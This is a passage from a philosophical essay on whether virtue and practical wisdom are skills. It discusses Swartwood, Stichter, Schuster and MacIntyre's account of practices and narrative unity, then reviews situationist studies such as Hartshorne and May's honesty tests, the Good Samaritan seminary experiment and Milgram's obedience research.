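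Marriages last or fail regardless of what the forecaster believes, so she can check her methods against the results, but no such result will ever show whether the woman who moved abroad was right to go. Looking at how someone made a decision can reveal that they made it badly, but two people who have both thought carefully and without prejudice may still disagree about whether to take the job. Swartwood accepts that our standards of good reflection, too, are learned from our own culture, and says that scientists are in the same position. He is right that everyone has to reason from some starting point, but scientists can also test their conclusions with experiments.

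### Practising on cases

In *Practice for Wisdom*, Swartwood details a method of practice using a controversy from Gandhi's life. Between 1917 and 1930 Gandhi lived at the Sabarmati Ashram, a community committed to *ahimsa*, or nonviolence. When a maimed calf lay there in agony and the surgeon could do nothing for it, the community had it killed by injection. A neighbour protested that nobody has the right to take life. Gandhi replied that this principle would also forbid using disinfectant, and would forbid killing a man who was murdering people with a sword when nobody dared to capture him. He compared the injection to a surgeon's knife, because both were meant to relieve suffering. His critics answered that nobody would kill a human being merely for being ill. Gandhi agreed, but said that he would end the life of a friend who was dying in agony and beyond help.

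A troop of monkeys that threatened the ashram's fruit and vegetables gave Gandhi more trouble. He eventually arrived at a principle that allows harm only when it is unavoidable and serves to sustain one's own body or protect those in one's care, or when it is for the sake of the creature itself. Without assuming that Gandhi was right about the calf or the monkeys, Swartwood uses the controversy to show that people can test a principle against cases and so work out what a value requires, fit it together with other values, or give it up. They can examine their goals in the same way. For instance, someone who works in the family butcher's shop might ask whether his work contributes to suffering in a way he would condemn elsewhere, and decide to look for another job.

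This is a good answer to the claim that nobody could practise judging ends, since Gandhi and his critics were plainly doing so. It is less clear whether such practice is reliable. Each test relies on a judgement about a case, and someone who sincerely believed that killing germs was wrong would have kept the neighbour's principle and stopped using disinfectant. The dissertation's example of James shows how this can go wrong without anyone noticing. The later method does include challenges from other people, and Gandhi received many angry letters. This improves on reflecting alone, but it helps most when the critics do not all share the same mistake.

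Swartwood reports a reply by another skill theorist, Cheng-hung Tsai, to the charge that living well is too broad an aim for anyone to practise. Tsai argues that people can divide it into a hierarchy of smaller goals and get feedback on those. This is true of many goals. A man can find out within a few months whether he is seeing more of his friends, or whether he still shouts at his children. But he does not learn this way how much time he should take from his work for his friends, which is the sort of question wisdom is meant to answer. Tsai also argues that some fields with poor feedback contain real experts. Swartwood adds that teachers and doctors often have to learn from late or ambiguous results. But a doctor often does eventually learn what was wrong with the patient.

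Jacobson's objection therefore leaves room for people to become wiser by catching their own biases, learning from critics, and getting better at particular parts of life. But it gives a strong reason to doubt that anyone could judge what to do with her whole life as a fire commander judges a fire, at a glance and usually correctly. Intuition that reliable depends on feedback, which decisions about a whole life rarely provide. Of Swartwood's five abilities, the intuitive one is the most doubtful in the case of wisdom, although it is the one the firefighting research supports best.

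Swartwood distinguishes the claim that wisdom is a skill from the weaker claim that it shares certain features with skills. He could keep the weaker claim even if no one can be an expert at living, because someone facing a hard decision about her life still has to deliberate, manage her feelings and learn from earlier mistakes.

### Many skills and one body of knowledge

Stichter instead gives up the idea of a single skill of living and treats virtues such as kindness and courage as separate skills. In his view, practical wisdom guides these skills by supplying knowledge of what is good and bad for people, and he does not count that knowledge as a skill.

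His account of this knowledge comes from the philosopher Susan Wolf, whose main idea is that nobody can fully know the value of one thing without knowing how it compares with everything else. Knowing what money is worth means knowing when to spend it and when to give it away. Knowing what physical safety is worth means knowing what to risk it for, which may include knowing whether a sum of money is worth a fight. Fully knowing the value of either would therefore require knowing the value of the other. Since courage draws on knowing the value of safety and generosity on knowing the value of money, to have either virtue completely requires the knowledge that belongs to both.

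Wolf allows that a person can have one virtue without having them all. Someone may know that a cause is worth risking his life for, which is the knowledge courage requires, and still be too frightened to act. Her view therefore leaves room for the generous coward, which makes it much easier to believe than the strict unity of the virtues that Aristotle defended. It also explains how someone could settle a conflict between honesty and kindness. They would need only a sound view of how much the truth and the other person's feelings matter in this case, not a third virtue to decide between them.

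One might object that ordinary people know the value of some things and not others. A nurse can know that a patient's claim to the truth outweighs her own embarrassment without knowing how it compares with national security. Wolf can accept this, because her argument concerns complete knowledge, and Stichter adds that people possess the knowledge in degrees. But incomplete knowledge might be local. The nurse could be an excellent judge of everything that comes up on a ward and a poor judge of what she owes other taxpayers. Such a person is consistent with Wolf's argument, which shows only that her knowledge is incomplete.

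Stichter's division of labour mostly avoids the feedback problem for the separate virtues, since someone who tries to comfort a friend can often see whether it worked. It eases the problem for evaluative knowledge but does not remove it. Such knowledge does not have to come from repeated practice with quick results. People also learn what matters from history, from argument, and from those who have lived differently, and Stichter cites the social scientist Bent Flyvbjerg's view that there is more than one method of finding out what is good or bad for people. But a society that teaches its members to overvalue wealth or despise a minority can distort what they learn in all these ways. Stichter recognises this danger and, following Flyvbjerg, holds that practical wisdom has to include an understanding of power and how it shapes our ideas about the good life.

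On this view, ranking ends is still not a matter of skill. Someone who wants to know how a good person decides between her work and her family would need an account of value, and would learn little from studies of expertise.

### Living as a role

Dougherty believes that the virtuous person resembles a good occupant of a role that involves skill, and that both sides have been wrong to compare her with someone who merely has the skill. A good occupant has the relevant ability and reliably does what the role demands. A practising surgeon who refuses to operate on a patient in need is a bad surgeon, however skilled she is, whereas nobody blames a retired surgeon for not operating, though she may be as skilled as ever. In at least some roles, a good occupant also cares about the activity for its own sake. If Serena Williams had won Wimbledon and then announced that she cared only about the prize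 money, people would have thought less of her as a tennis player, though not of her skill.

Dougherty suggests that "human being" is a role whose activity is living. This follows Aristotle, who introduced the human good by comparing human beings with flute-players and sculptors, whose good lies in doing their characteristic activity well. It also gives Dougherty a reply to the objection that virtue requires practical wisdom and skill does not. A good doctor, considered as a doctor, is concerned with doing well as a doctor and judges well about it, though she is not concerned with what makes a human life go well overall. That gives her a counterpart of practical wisdom, which Dougherty thinks is all the comparison between virtue and skill requires.

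The proposal deals well with motivation, as Gary Watson's similar distinction does, but less well with scope. People occupy many roles at once. A surgeon whose operation overruns on the evening of her daughter's school concert faces one demand as a surgeon and another as a mother, and neither role determines which should give way. If being human is a further role, she has to decide as a human being, which makes that role unlike any that Dougherty compares it with. Beginners at tennis can find out what playing well involves by learning the game, but it is much less obvious how a beginner at living would find out what living well involves.

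### What would count as success

*The Skill Model* (Schuster 2023) turns this last difficulty into a dilemma for what it calls "agent-centered" theories. These theories hold that right acts are right because a virtuous person would do them, and their defenders explain the virtuous person's reasoning by comparing it with skill.

Ordinary skills have standards of success that do not depend on the expert. A good fried egg has set whites and a runny yolk. A cook whose whites are always raw is not good at frying eggs, even if she or an expert approves of them. Beginners improve by comparing what they produce with the standard. A good cook need not follow rules mechanically, and she may fail if her stove breaks down, but the standard explains why her way of cooking counts as skilled.

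If living well has an independent standard, such as promoting welfare or respecting other people, then the comparison with skill works, but good acts are good because they meet that standard, not because a virtuous person would do them. If there is no such standard and the wise person's judgement determines what counts as living well, then virtue remains central, but comparing wise people with cooks and cyclists no longer helps explain how they reason. Schuster argues that Swartwood faces the first difficulty, because the firefighters he uses as examples take their goals as given, and that Stichter faces the second, because on his view wise people reflect on the goals themselves. Schuster adds that this may not trouble Stichter much, since he has not set out to defend an agent-centred theory.

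Tsai's answer, as Schuster describes it, is that people also specify the ends of ordinary skills for themselves. One person swims to win races and another for therapy, and even a chess master would be foolish to make beating a supercomputer her goal. Schuster finds this too subjective. A beginner who swims a single length may have met a sensible goal, but he is not yet a skilled swimmer. A chess master who holds out for forty moves against the computer shows great skill even if her goal was to win. And if people could set their own standards for living, a selfish man could choose one that left out charity and meet it.

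Some virtue theorists would look for a position between the two. They hold that human flourishing depends partly on facts about human biology, psychology and social life, so nobody can simply decide what it consists in. This rules out the selfish man's standard. But most of these theorists also count acting virtuously as part of flourishing. To that extent, while a cook can check her cooking by looking at the egg, a learner would already have to know whether she was acting well to tell whether she was flourishing.

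Schuster himself recommends accepting independent standards and keeping the comparison with skill. Someone who is asking whether virtue is a skill, and has no prior attachment to agent-centred theories, gives up very little by doing this. It would also make it easier to treat living as a domain, because something would count as success in it. It would not fully answer Jacobson, though, because a standard can exist without people being able to tell whether they have met it. Two parents might agree that their children's welfare is what matters, move to another city for a better school, and still not know twenty years later whether the children would have been happier if they had stayed.

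## MacIntyre on practices, whole lives and traditions

Alasdair MacIntyre (1929–2025) was a Scottish philosopher who spent most of his career in the United States. His *After Virtue* (1981) was one of the books that revived the study of virtue among English-speaking philosophers. In it, he started with activities that are plainly domains, such as chess, farming and medicine, rather than asking whether living is itself a domain. He asked which traits people need to do these activities well, then what holds the activities together in one life, and finally how a life depends on the history of a community.

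### Practices and their goods

In *The Nature of the Virtues*, an extract from chapter 14 of the book, MacIntyre (1981) uses "practice" in a special sense, to mean a complex, cooperative activity with its own standards of excellence. By trying to meet those standards, people achieve goods that belong to the activity, and over time they extend their abilities and their ideas of what is worth aiming at. Football, farming, physics, painting and the making of family life are practices, but throwing a football well and planting turnips are not. Practices are therefore domains, though many domains are too simple to be practices.

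MacIntyre explains the goods of a practice with a story about chess. An adult wants to teach the game to a clever seven-year-old who has no interest in it but loves sweets. He offers fifty cents' worth of sweets for each weekly game and the same again for a win, and he plays so that winning is difficult but possible. The child plays to win, but as long as only the sweets matter, the child has every reason to cheat whenever it would work. With luck, the child comes to enjoy what chess itself offers, such as a particular kind of analysis and strategic imagination. Cheating would then spoil what the child now wants from the game.

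Sweets are an external good of chess, as money, prestige and status are for adult players. People can get external goods in other ways, and when one person has them, they are usually not available to others. The internal goods of chess come only from playing chess or a very similar game, and only people with that experience can judge them. Achieving internal goods also benefits everyone involved in the practice. When W. G. Grace found new ways of batting, he enriched cricket for other cricketers too.

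MacIntyre argues that a practice requires technical skills but is more than a set of them, even when they serve a single purpose, because its goals change as it develops. Medieval painters made icons of saints, and nobody asked whether the face in an icon looked like St Peter's. Some Flemish and German painters of the fifteenth century aimed at likeness, down to the heavy eyelids and the lines around the mouth. In MacIntyre's view, Rembrandt combined the two. These changes required painters to revise their idea of what a portrait was for, not only to improve their brushwork.

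Stichter thinks the ends of a skill are fixed, while Swartwood thinks experts sometimes work out their own. On MacIntyre's account both could be right, because a skill serves a given end, and people revise that end as participants in a practice with a history.

### Why practices need virtues

MacIntyre first defines a virtue as an acquired quality that people need to achieve the internal goods of practices, a definition he calls partial and tentative. Honesty, justice and courage are his main examples. Learners have to accept that others know better, listen to criticism, answer it truthfully, recognise what they owe to whom, and sometimes take risks. A violin student who lies to her teacher about what she has practised may still get her certificate, but she will not learn to play as well as she could.

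The virtues also shape relations between the people who share a practice. Suppose one of four friends dies in unclear circumstances. A second friend finds out what happened, tells the third the truth and lies to the fourth. He may only have wanted to spare the fourth pain, but he no longer has the same friendship with both. A professor who marks one student down because he dislikes the student's dandruff also puts that student in a different position from the rest of the class. Societies disagree about when a lie is permissible, and many of us learned as children to praise an elderly great-aunt's new hat even if we disliked it. MacIntyre thinks that these societies' codes all still recognise truthfulness as a virtue.

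One objection is that some great chess players are nasty people. MacIntyre accepts this, but says that they depend on the virtues of others to keep the practice going, and that they do not gain its internal goods themselves. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler found the last claim hard to believe. In a postscript to the second edition of *After Virtue* (1984), MacIntyre replied with the example of a grandmaster who cares only about winning. Such a player could get the same satisfaction from any other competition he was good at, so he gains nothing specific to chess.

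That deals with one kind of nasty grandmaster, but another might love chess for its own sake, never cheat at the board, study his defeats honestly, and still lie to his wife about money. He has all the honesty that chess requires, and he seems to enjoy everything chess has to offer. The argument from practices therefore supports honesty within a practice, which is what a defender of local virtue believes in. If MacIntyre had stopped there, he would have been defending local virtue too.

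### Three things that practices leave out

MacIntyre gives three reasons for going further. The most important is that practices make conflicting demands. Gauguin left his family behind to paint in Polynesia, and Lenin refused to listen to Beethoven because of his political obligations. The surgeon whose operation clashed with her daughter's concert faced the same kind of conflict. Anyone who has only the standards of the two practices to go by has to choose arbitrarily. The goods of each practice then seem to matter only because somebody happened to choose them, which is the modern view of value that MacIntyre set out to oppose.

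Some virtues are also incomplete without a view wider than a single practice. Patience means waiting without complaint, but not for just anything. A teacher can often tell from teaching experience whether another month is likely to help a slow pupil, but whether she should give up her evenings to this pupil for years depends on what else those evenings are for. Justice involves giving people what they deserve, and to compare what a footballer and a midwife deserve, we would have to compare the goods each has contributed to.

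Lastly, MacIntyre thinks that one virtue, which he calls integrity or constancy, makes no sense except by reference to a whole life. He describes it as singleness of purpose. A soldier can show courage in an hour, but not constancy. To find out whether a woman has it, we would want to know whether what she cared about at thirty still guided her at fifty, when it had become inconvenient, and at home as well as at work. MacIntyre finds the virtue in Jane Austen's novels, where constancy is a condition of having other virtues, much as practical wisdom is for Aristotle.

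This seems right about constancy. "Integrity" also has a narrower use. People who praise a judge's integrity may mean only that nobody can bribe her. But they would probably stop using the word for her if they learned that she took bribes in her other job as a school governor.

### Life as a quest

In chapter 15, MacIntyre tries to show that a life can have the required unity. He begins with single actions, such as a man digging in his garden. The man might be preparing it for winter, taking exercise or pleasing his wife. To find out, we could ask whether he would carry on if he learned that his wife didn't care about the garden. If he would stop, his digging belongs to the history of a marriage, and if he would carry on, it may belong to the yearly routine of a household. MacIntyre concludes that we understand actions by placing them in stories, and that people live these stories before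 anyone tells them.

MacIntyre then extends the idea to a whole life. Each person is the subject of a single story that runs from birth to death, and others can ask her to account for what she did at any point in it. This step is less secure than the one before. The history of the man's marriage may explain why he is digging, but it need not go back to his schooldays or forward to his old age. Accountability does reach across a whole life. A man of sixty, for example, is still responsible for a debt he took on at forty.

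MacIntyre has in mind the story of a quest for the good. Unlike miners, who know what gold is before they look for it, people on a quest begin with only a rough idea of what they want and come to understand it better through the dangers and temptations they meet. He provisionally concludes that the good life is "the life spent in seeking for the good life for man".

The formula excludes some lives, even though it looks circular. The heir who devoted himself to the family firm without ever asking whether it deserved his devotion was not seeking anything. The formula also adds to the list of virtues, because people who want to find out how to live need self-knowledge and communities in which they can discuss the question. But it does not rank any ends. MacIntyre hopes that seekers will arrive at a conception of the good that lets them put other goods in order, but in *After Virtue* he says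 little about what that conception would contain.

### What tradition adds

Everyone begins the search already holding social roles. A woman is somebody's daughter, a citizen of some country and perhaps a member of a profession, and each role brings inherited debts and expectations. MacIntyre criticises the young German who thinks that, because he was born after 1945, what the Nazis did has no bearing on his relations with Jewish people of his own age. People need not accept an inherited role as it stands, and rebelling against it is one way of taking it seriously. For MacIntyre, a healthy tradition is a long argument about the goods it exists to pursue. The staff of a good hospital, for instance, keep arguing about what good medicine is.

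Tradition also partly answers Jacobson, who denied that anyone could get adequate feedback on decisions about a whole life. One person may never discover that her standards are wrong, but over several generations the followers of a tradition can discover that they cannot solve problems they regard as serious. If a rival tradition explains this failure better than they can, they have good reason to change or abandon their views. MacIntyre admits that nothing guarantees this, and that the followers of two traditions might find no rational way to settle a disagreement.

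This is a reasonable account of how societies learn, but it is less helpful to individuals, who have to decide what to do before the results are known. Someone born early in a tradition's decline may live by its mistakes in good faith and never encounter a reason to doubt them.

### Learned locally, tested against a whole life

MacIntyre largely agrees with the local reply about how people acquire virtues. They learn, or fail to learn, to exercise them within particular communities and institutions. But he agrees with the scope objection about what makes a trait a virtue. In chapter 15 he says that the so-called virtues of a good committee man or a good gambler are professional skills, which people use where they are effective. Someone with a genuine virtue shows it in very different situations, including some where it brings no success. In Homer's *Iliad*, Hector shows the same courage when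 he parts from his wife Andromache and when he faces Achilles in battle.

The 1984 postscript makes the requirement stricter. To be a virtue, a quality must pass the tests of all three stages: it must help people achieve the goods of practices, contribute to a good whole life, and have a place in the pursuit of the good within a tradition. MacIntyre's example is ruthlessness. The leader of an expedition into the wilderness may have to drive people on without much regard for their feelings, and everyone's survival may depend on it, but the same behavior at home would ruin a family. MacIntyre says that the leader's ruthlessness was never a virtue, though a defender of local virtue might call it a virtue suited to expeditions. The relevant virtue would be knowing when to be ruthless, which takes practical wisdom.

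This doesn't commit him to Aristotle's view that whoever has one virtue in the strict sense has them all. He argues that a devoted Nazi could have real courage. Anyone re-educating such a Nazi would have to teach him humility and charity almost from the beginning, but the Nazi would already know how to face danger without being cowardly or reckless. Birondo, by contrast, regards the courage of drug cartel hitmen as an imitation.

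It isn't obvious how the Nazi's courage passes the test of a whole life, since his life is not a good one. MacIntyre presumably means that good lives need courage, even if a particular courageous man leads a bad life. On that reading, the test determines which qualities are virtues, and whether a given person has one is a separate question. The breadth of the trait matters to that question, because MacIntyre also says that nobody can be genuinely courageous or truthful only on occasion. These claims are about which traits deserve to be called virtues, and they leave open how many people have any.

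### The nurse again

MacIntyre distinguishes medicine, which is a practice, from hospitals, which are institutions. Hospitals must pursue money, power and status to support medicine, but that pursuit can also corrupt it. When the nurse admits to giving a wrong dose, she upholds the standards of her practice, even though the admission does her some harm and may damage the hospital's reputation. MacIntyre thinks acts like hers sustain practices, and his account describes her better than the simple skill view could.

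Her work might not have met his definition, since he believes most modern jobs serve only external goods. Sinnicks, in a doctoral thesis on MacIntyre and the philosophy of work, argues that working life can fit the account better than MacIntyre realises. Nursing is one of the easier cases, because nurses can care about both their pay and the excellence of their work.

If she is truthful only at the bedside, MacIntyre seems committed to saying that she has a professional skill but lacks the virtue of honesty. That is too harsh, because people use professional skills where they expect them to work, whereas she tells the truth even when it harms her. MacIntyre also remarks that most of us are incompletely and unevenly educated in the virtues for much of our lives, so he could better describe her honesty as the beginning of a virtue that she has not yet extended to her dealings with the state.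 She still has something to learn about honesty itself, unlike the people whom defenders of local virtue give as examples.

The reason she has not extended it may lie as much in society as in her. In *What More Needs to Be Said?*, a reply to critics, MacIntyre (2008) describes modern people as moving between two kinds of situation. In families, workplaces and neighbourhoods they ask how they can work together for goods they share. As consumers and competitors in the labour market they act as separate individuals with their own preferences. Compartmentalization, which he had also discussed in a 1999 essay, lets them attend to one role at a time, so they suffer less inner conflict but know themselves less well. The nurse is part of a team on the ward, but when she opens the tax form she considers only her own interests. This would explain why she never connects the two situations, though it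 wouldn't excuse her.

She might answer that she owes nothing to a state that is not a real community, and MacIntyre's criticism of modern states gives her some support. But her taxes may also pay for other people's nurses. If she cares about patients in general and not only her own, she already has a reason to fill in the form honestly.

### Evil practices

If virtues are traits that sustain practices, and some practices are evil, a virtue might be a trait that makes people good at doing evil. Critics suggested torture as an example. MacIntyre doubts that torture meets his definition of a practice, but he grants that there may be evil practices. Respectable practices can also lead to evil, as when a painter neglects his family or an honourable war turns savage. He replies that calling courage a virtue does not mean approving of everything courage makes possible. People can condemn a practice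 as unjust even if they first learned what justice is by taking part in practices. He adds that a community needs moral laws as well as virtues, and that these laws apply to practices too.

The reply shows that MacIntyre is not committed to endorsing torture, but it does less to explain what disqualifies the torturer's ideals. A torturer might see his work as part of a life of service, shared with colleagues and admired by his family, in a country with a long tradition of argument about how to treat its enemies. MacIntyre could say that the torturer isn't sincerely seeking the good. Yet plenty of sincere people have sought it within traditions that accepted slavery. To say they were mistaken, MacIntyre needs a view of what is good for human beings that does not simply come from their tradition.

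His later work moves towards such a view. In *After Virtue* he had tried to do without what he called Aristotle's "metaphysical biology", the idea that human beings have a purpose by nature as members of a species. In *Dependent Rational Animals* (1999) he withdrew the claim that ethics could be independent of biology. Human beings start life helpless, and illness, injury and age make many of them helpless again, so they need virtues for receiving care as well as for giving it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alasdair Chalmers MacIntyre* describes the book as a study of people's social needs and debts. In 2008 MacIntyre went further and said that human beings, like plants and other animals, have an end by nature, which he had spelled out inadequately in *After Virtue*.

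This brings MacIntyre closer to the independent standard that Schuster recommended. If all human beings depend on care and trust, someone who makes a career of exploiting helplessness is damaging what everyone needs, even if his tradition approves. But MacIntyre now has to defend the claim that human nature has an end, which many philosophers reject. The claim also doesn't settle most everyday conflicts between goods. The philosopher Russell Keat had pointed out that friendship and some bodily pleasures are neither internal nor external to practices. MacIntyre conceded this, and also that he had not explained how people might rank such different goods in a flourishing life.

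He returned to the problem in *Ethics in the Conflicts of Modernity* (2016), which ends with the stories of four lives. According to a review in the Claremont Review of Books, he argues that Gauguin's conflict does not disprove the existence of a final end, because people can fulfil themselves in several ways and different virtues matter more at different ages. One of the four lives is that of Sandra Day O'Connor, a justice of the US Supreme Court, who often decided cases by balancing the government's interests against citizens' rights. MacIntyre objects that without a standard for weighing them, this is little more than negotiating as one goes. *MacIntyre and the Conflicts of Corporate Modernity*, a guest editor's preface to a journal issue on his work, stresses how closely the book connects its conditions for acting well, which are good reasons for one's desires, sound practical reasoning,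 the virtues, and a final end towards which one directs one's actions. By this stage of his work, ranking one's ends and giving one's life unity are almost the same thing, as they are in Aristotle.

### Strawson's objection

The British philosopher Galen Strawson denies that a good life has to be a story. In *Against Narrativity* (2004), he rejects both the psychological thesis that people normally experience their lives as stories and the ethical thesis that they ought to. Some people, whom he calls Diachronic, naturally think of their present self as something that existed years ago and will exist years from now. Episodic people, such as Strawson, do not. He remembers falling out of a boat, with the water rushing up to meet him. He knows this happened to the same human being, but has no sense that it happened to the self he is now.

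In his view, Episodic people can be as loyal, loving and responsible as anyone else. Their past can shape them without their thinking about it, just as musicians' earlier practice affects how they play even when they don't remember practising. He cares about how he is now, not what he has made of his life. He also suspects that people who tell themselves stories about their lives nearly always falsify them to some extent, although he doesn't think this is inevitable.

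Strawson's argument creates a dilemma for MacIntyre. Any life, even a dog's or a horse's, can be the subject of a good biography. If narrative unity means only that a life develops in a connected way, every life has it and it cannot be an achievement. If it means that people must see their own lives as stories, many good people lack it. Strawson acknowledges that MacIntyre does not explicitly make this second claim in the passages he quotes, but thinks that MacIntyre's idea of a life spent seeking the good strongly suggests it.

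According to the Claremont Review of Books, MacIntyre replies in the 2016 book that people need not consult their life story before every decision. He says they often reflect on it afterwards, and that it would be foolish not to reflect on it before choosing a university or a husband. Strawson could follow this sensible advice without feeling that his life was a story. Before taking a new job, he could look at how the human being called Galen Strawson had fared in similar jobs, much as he might look at a friend's record before advising that friend.

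*Spectator to One's Own Life* replies more directly, arguing that a life without any sense of a lasting self would probably be psychologically fragmented and would certainly lack the capacity for integrity. Promises are a good test of the second claim. Suppose an Episodic man promised a dying friend fifteen years ago that he would look after her son, who now needs money. If he thinks the promise binds only the earlier self who made it, he lacks integrity. But he may feel no connection with that earlier self and still accept that he, the same human being, gave his word. In that case, he does not seem to lack integrity.

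MacIntyre's account could survive this objection if it no longer required people to see their lives as stories but still required them to answer for their lives. The nurse can notice what is wrong with her tax return without seeing her life as a quest. A friend who knew about the tax return and about her honesty on the ward could ask her to explain the difference, and she would owe the friend an answer even if she had no interest in her past and no idea where her life was going.

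## Studies of moral behaviour across situations

Psychologists have studied moral behaviour across situations by testing the same people in several situations, or by changing one situation and counting how many people act differently. According to *Aristotelian Moral Psychology and the Situationist Challenge*, the situationists' case against broad character traits has rested largely on four studies: tests of schoolchildren's honesty, Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience, a study of people leaving phone booths, and an experiment on trainee ministers. Only the study of schoolchildren gave each person more than one test, so only that study directly measured whether individuals behaved consistently across situations.

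### Hartshorne and May's schoolchildren

In the second half of the 1920s, Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May ran the Character Education Inquiry at Teachers College, Columbia University. Many American schools were adopting programmes to teach virtues, and most supporters expected a child who learned honesty in class to be honest elsewhere. May suspected that habits carried over only between situations with elements in common. The Inquiry's main study of deceit tested 10,865 pupils for about four hours each (Fairchild, 2006).

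The tests gave pupils chances to cheat in classwork, homework, athletic contests and party games. In one, pupils took a vocabulary test and the researchers secretly copied their answers. At a later lesson, the pupils marked their own papers with an answer key, and the researchers compared the papers with the copies to find altered answers. In another, children had to solve a puzzle with their eyes shut. For one version with wooden blocks, the chance of succeeding three times in a row without peeping was 1 in 4,096. To test for stealing, the researchers handed out boxes of puzzles that each contained a dime, and used the seating plan to work out who had kept it. They also asked pupils whether they had cheated, which gave those who had cheated an opportunity to lie.

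Hartshorne and May concluded that neither honesty nor deceit was a unified trait. The correlations between different kinds of test averaged only a little over 0.2, on a scale where 0 means that one result doesn't help predict another and 1 means that it predicts the other perfectly. A child who used the answer key might well leave the dime in its box. Hartshorne and May remarked that many boys had separate vocabularies for Sunday school, the dinner table and the alley, and never mixed them. John Doris, in the chapter *Character and Consistency* of his book *Lack of Character*, emphasises that the children were inconsistent even across quite similar situations, and takes such findings as evidence for local traits.

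These low correlations are a separate finding from the effect of situations on how much children cheat. Time magazine reported on May's earlier tests of 245 pupils at a Manhattan school. Only 3 per cent cheated under close watch, and more did when the teachers left the room or stopped paying attention. That result alone doesn't show whether individual children were consistent, because those most inclined to cheat might have been the same in both conditions. The correlations are better evidence of how broad a virtue is because they compare the same child's behaviour on different tests.

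Later researchers found more consistency in the results than Hartshorne and May had. Maller, who had worked on the Inquiry, used Charles Spearman's method to check whether a common factor could explain the correlations, and found signs of one. In 1963 Roger Burton reanalysed the honesty tests and found a modest general tendency to resist temptation, although he agreed that children do not divide neatly into the honest and the dishonest. Hartshorne and May themselves accepted that pupils had some consistency of character, which they thought pupils acquired before the fifth grade. They also said they had measured deception only in certain types of situation. Most of these were in school, and none involved a close friend or a serious loss to anyone.

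### The seminarians

In *From Jerusalem to Jericho*, Darley and Batson (1973) staged an emergency for students at Princeton Theological Seminary. Each student prepared a short talk, either on the parable of the Good Samaritan or on careers for seminary graduates, and then walked to another building to record it. An assistant told some students they were late, others to go straight over, and the rest that they had a few minutes to spare. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway, coughing and groaning.

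Of the 40 students in the analysis, 16 offered some help. Sixty-three per cent of those with time to spare did so, compared with 45 per cent of those told to go straight over and 10 per cent of those who were late. Several students on their way to talk about the Good Samaritan stepped over the man.

Darley and Batson assigned students to the conditions at random, so the groups should have been roughly alike in character. Many of those who hurried past would probably have stopped if they had not been in a hurry. This is indirect evidence that ordinary helpfulness has limited breadth. But each student met the man only once, so nobody can tell whether the one late student who helped was also unusually kind to his family, or whether he would have stopped the following week.

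The most famous comparison in the study also rests on only 18 people. Five of the eight students with time to spare helped, as did one of the ten who were late. The evidence about the parable is weaker than people often suppose. Of the students who were going to talk about it, 53 per cent helped, compared with 29 per cent of the others. The difference was not statistically significant, but a study of 40 people could easily miss a real effect of that size, as the psychologist Anthony Greenwald pointed out in 1975.

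Darley and Batson had also given the students questionnaires about their religion. The answers did not predict who would stop, but they did predict how the helpers behaved. Some refused to leave after the man said he only needed to rest, and insisted on taking him for coffee or telling him about Christ. These students tended to hold more orthodox beliefs, while students who saw religion as a continuing search were more likely to take the man at his word. Darley and Batson suggest that people decide instantly whether to stop, that the situation largely controls this decision, and that personality has more time to affect what they do next.

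### Obedience

Stanley Milgram, who wanted to understand how ordinary people had taken part in the Holocaust, published his first obedience study in 1963. He recruited 40 men from around New Haven, Connecticut, and told them that the experiment was about memory and learning. Each man was told to give a supposed fellow volunteer an electric shock for every mistake, and to raise the voltage each time. The other man was an actor and received no shocks. At 300 volts he pounded on the wall, and soon afterwards he stopped responding. Whenever a participant hesitated, the experimenter calmly told him to continue. Twenty-six of the 40 went up to the maximum of 450 volts, many of them in obvious distress.

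Milgram then varied the situation with new participants. When they had to hold the victim's hand on a metal plate, 30 per cent obeyed to the end. When the experimenter gave his orders by telephone, about 20 per cent did. When two other apparent volunteers refused to go on, only 10 per cent continued to the last switch.

Researchers have since repeated the procedure, but for ethical reasons they stop at 150 volts, the point at which the victim first demands to be let out in most of Milgram's versions. In a study that Jerry Burger published in 2009, 70 per cent of American participants were ready to continue past that point, compared with 82.5 per cent in the closest of Milgram's own conditions, a difference that was not statistically significant. Dariusz Doliński, Tomasz Grzyb and colleagues reported in 2017 that 72 of 80 Polish participants went as far as they were asked to. High obedience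 in the early stages is therefore a solid finding. The later, most disturbing stages have no comparable modern test, although most of Milgram's participants who passed 150 volts went on to the end.

It is less clear whether the obedient participants believed the shocks were real. In 2020, Gina Perry and colleagues analysed an unpublished study by Milgram's assistant. In 18 of 23 variations, participants who were fully convinced that the shocks hurt gave lower shocks on average than those who had doubts. Some of the obedience may therefore have come from participants who suspected that nobody was getting hurt.

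Milgram's studies, like the seminary experiment, tested each person in only one condition, which limits them as evidence about how broad virtues are. Comparing the conditions makes it very likely that many people who would refuse an order given by telephone would obey it from someone standing beside them. But we can't tell from this how a man who gave 450 volts treated his neighbours, or whether one who refused was brave at work.

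People in the same situation still behaved differently. In Milgram's first study, 35 per cent refused to finish. Among the seminarians, those in more of a hurry tended to help less, with a correlation of −0.37. David Funder and Daniel Ozer calculated in 1983 that the effects of the situation in several classic experiments, including Milgram's, were equivalent to correlations of about 0.4. This is not much larger than the correlations of around 0.3 that critics had dismissed as too weak to support belief in traits.

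### Findings that failed to replicate

Alice Isen and Paula Levin's phone-booth study, published in 1972, produced the most striking result of the four. They left a dime in the coin return of some public telephones in shopping centres. As each caller came out, a woman dropped a folder of papers nearby. Fourteen of the 16 people who had found a dime helped her pick them up, but only one of the other 25 did. Philosophers often cited this as proof that something trivial could determine whether a person acted kindly.

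Two attempts to repeat the study, by Gregory Blevins and Terrance Murphy in 1974 and by James Weyant and Russell Clark in 1977, found no such effect. Levin and Isen did find one in 1975 with a different task, in which callers could post a letter that someone had left behind. A good mood may make people somewhat more helpful, but there is no good reason to believe that, for nearly everyone, helping depends on finding a dime.

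Some later findings about honesty have also failed to replicate. In 2008 Nina Mazar, On Amir and Dan Ariely reported that people did not cheat on a self-marked test if they had first tried to recall the Ten Commandments. A 2018 joint replication by Bruno Verschuere and colleagues found no reduction in cheating in its main analysis, which covered 19 laboratories and more than 4,600 people. A 2012 paper claimed that people report their figures more honestly if they sign a declaration at the top of a form rather than at the bottom. The same researchers later failed to replicate the result, and the journal retracted the paper in 2021 after other researchers found evidence of fabricated data.

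These failures weaken the claim that tiny, morally irrelevant details control what people do, but they do much less to weaken the claim that traits are narrow. Being late or having an insistent scientist at one's side is more than a tiny detail, and the low correlations among the schoolchildren's tests did not depend on the findings about dimes or signatures.

### Why single acts vary while averages stay stable

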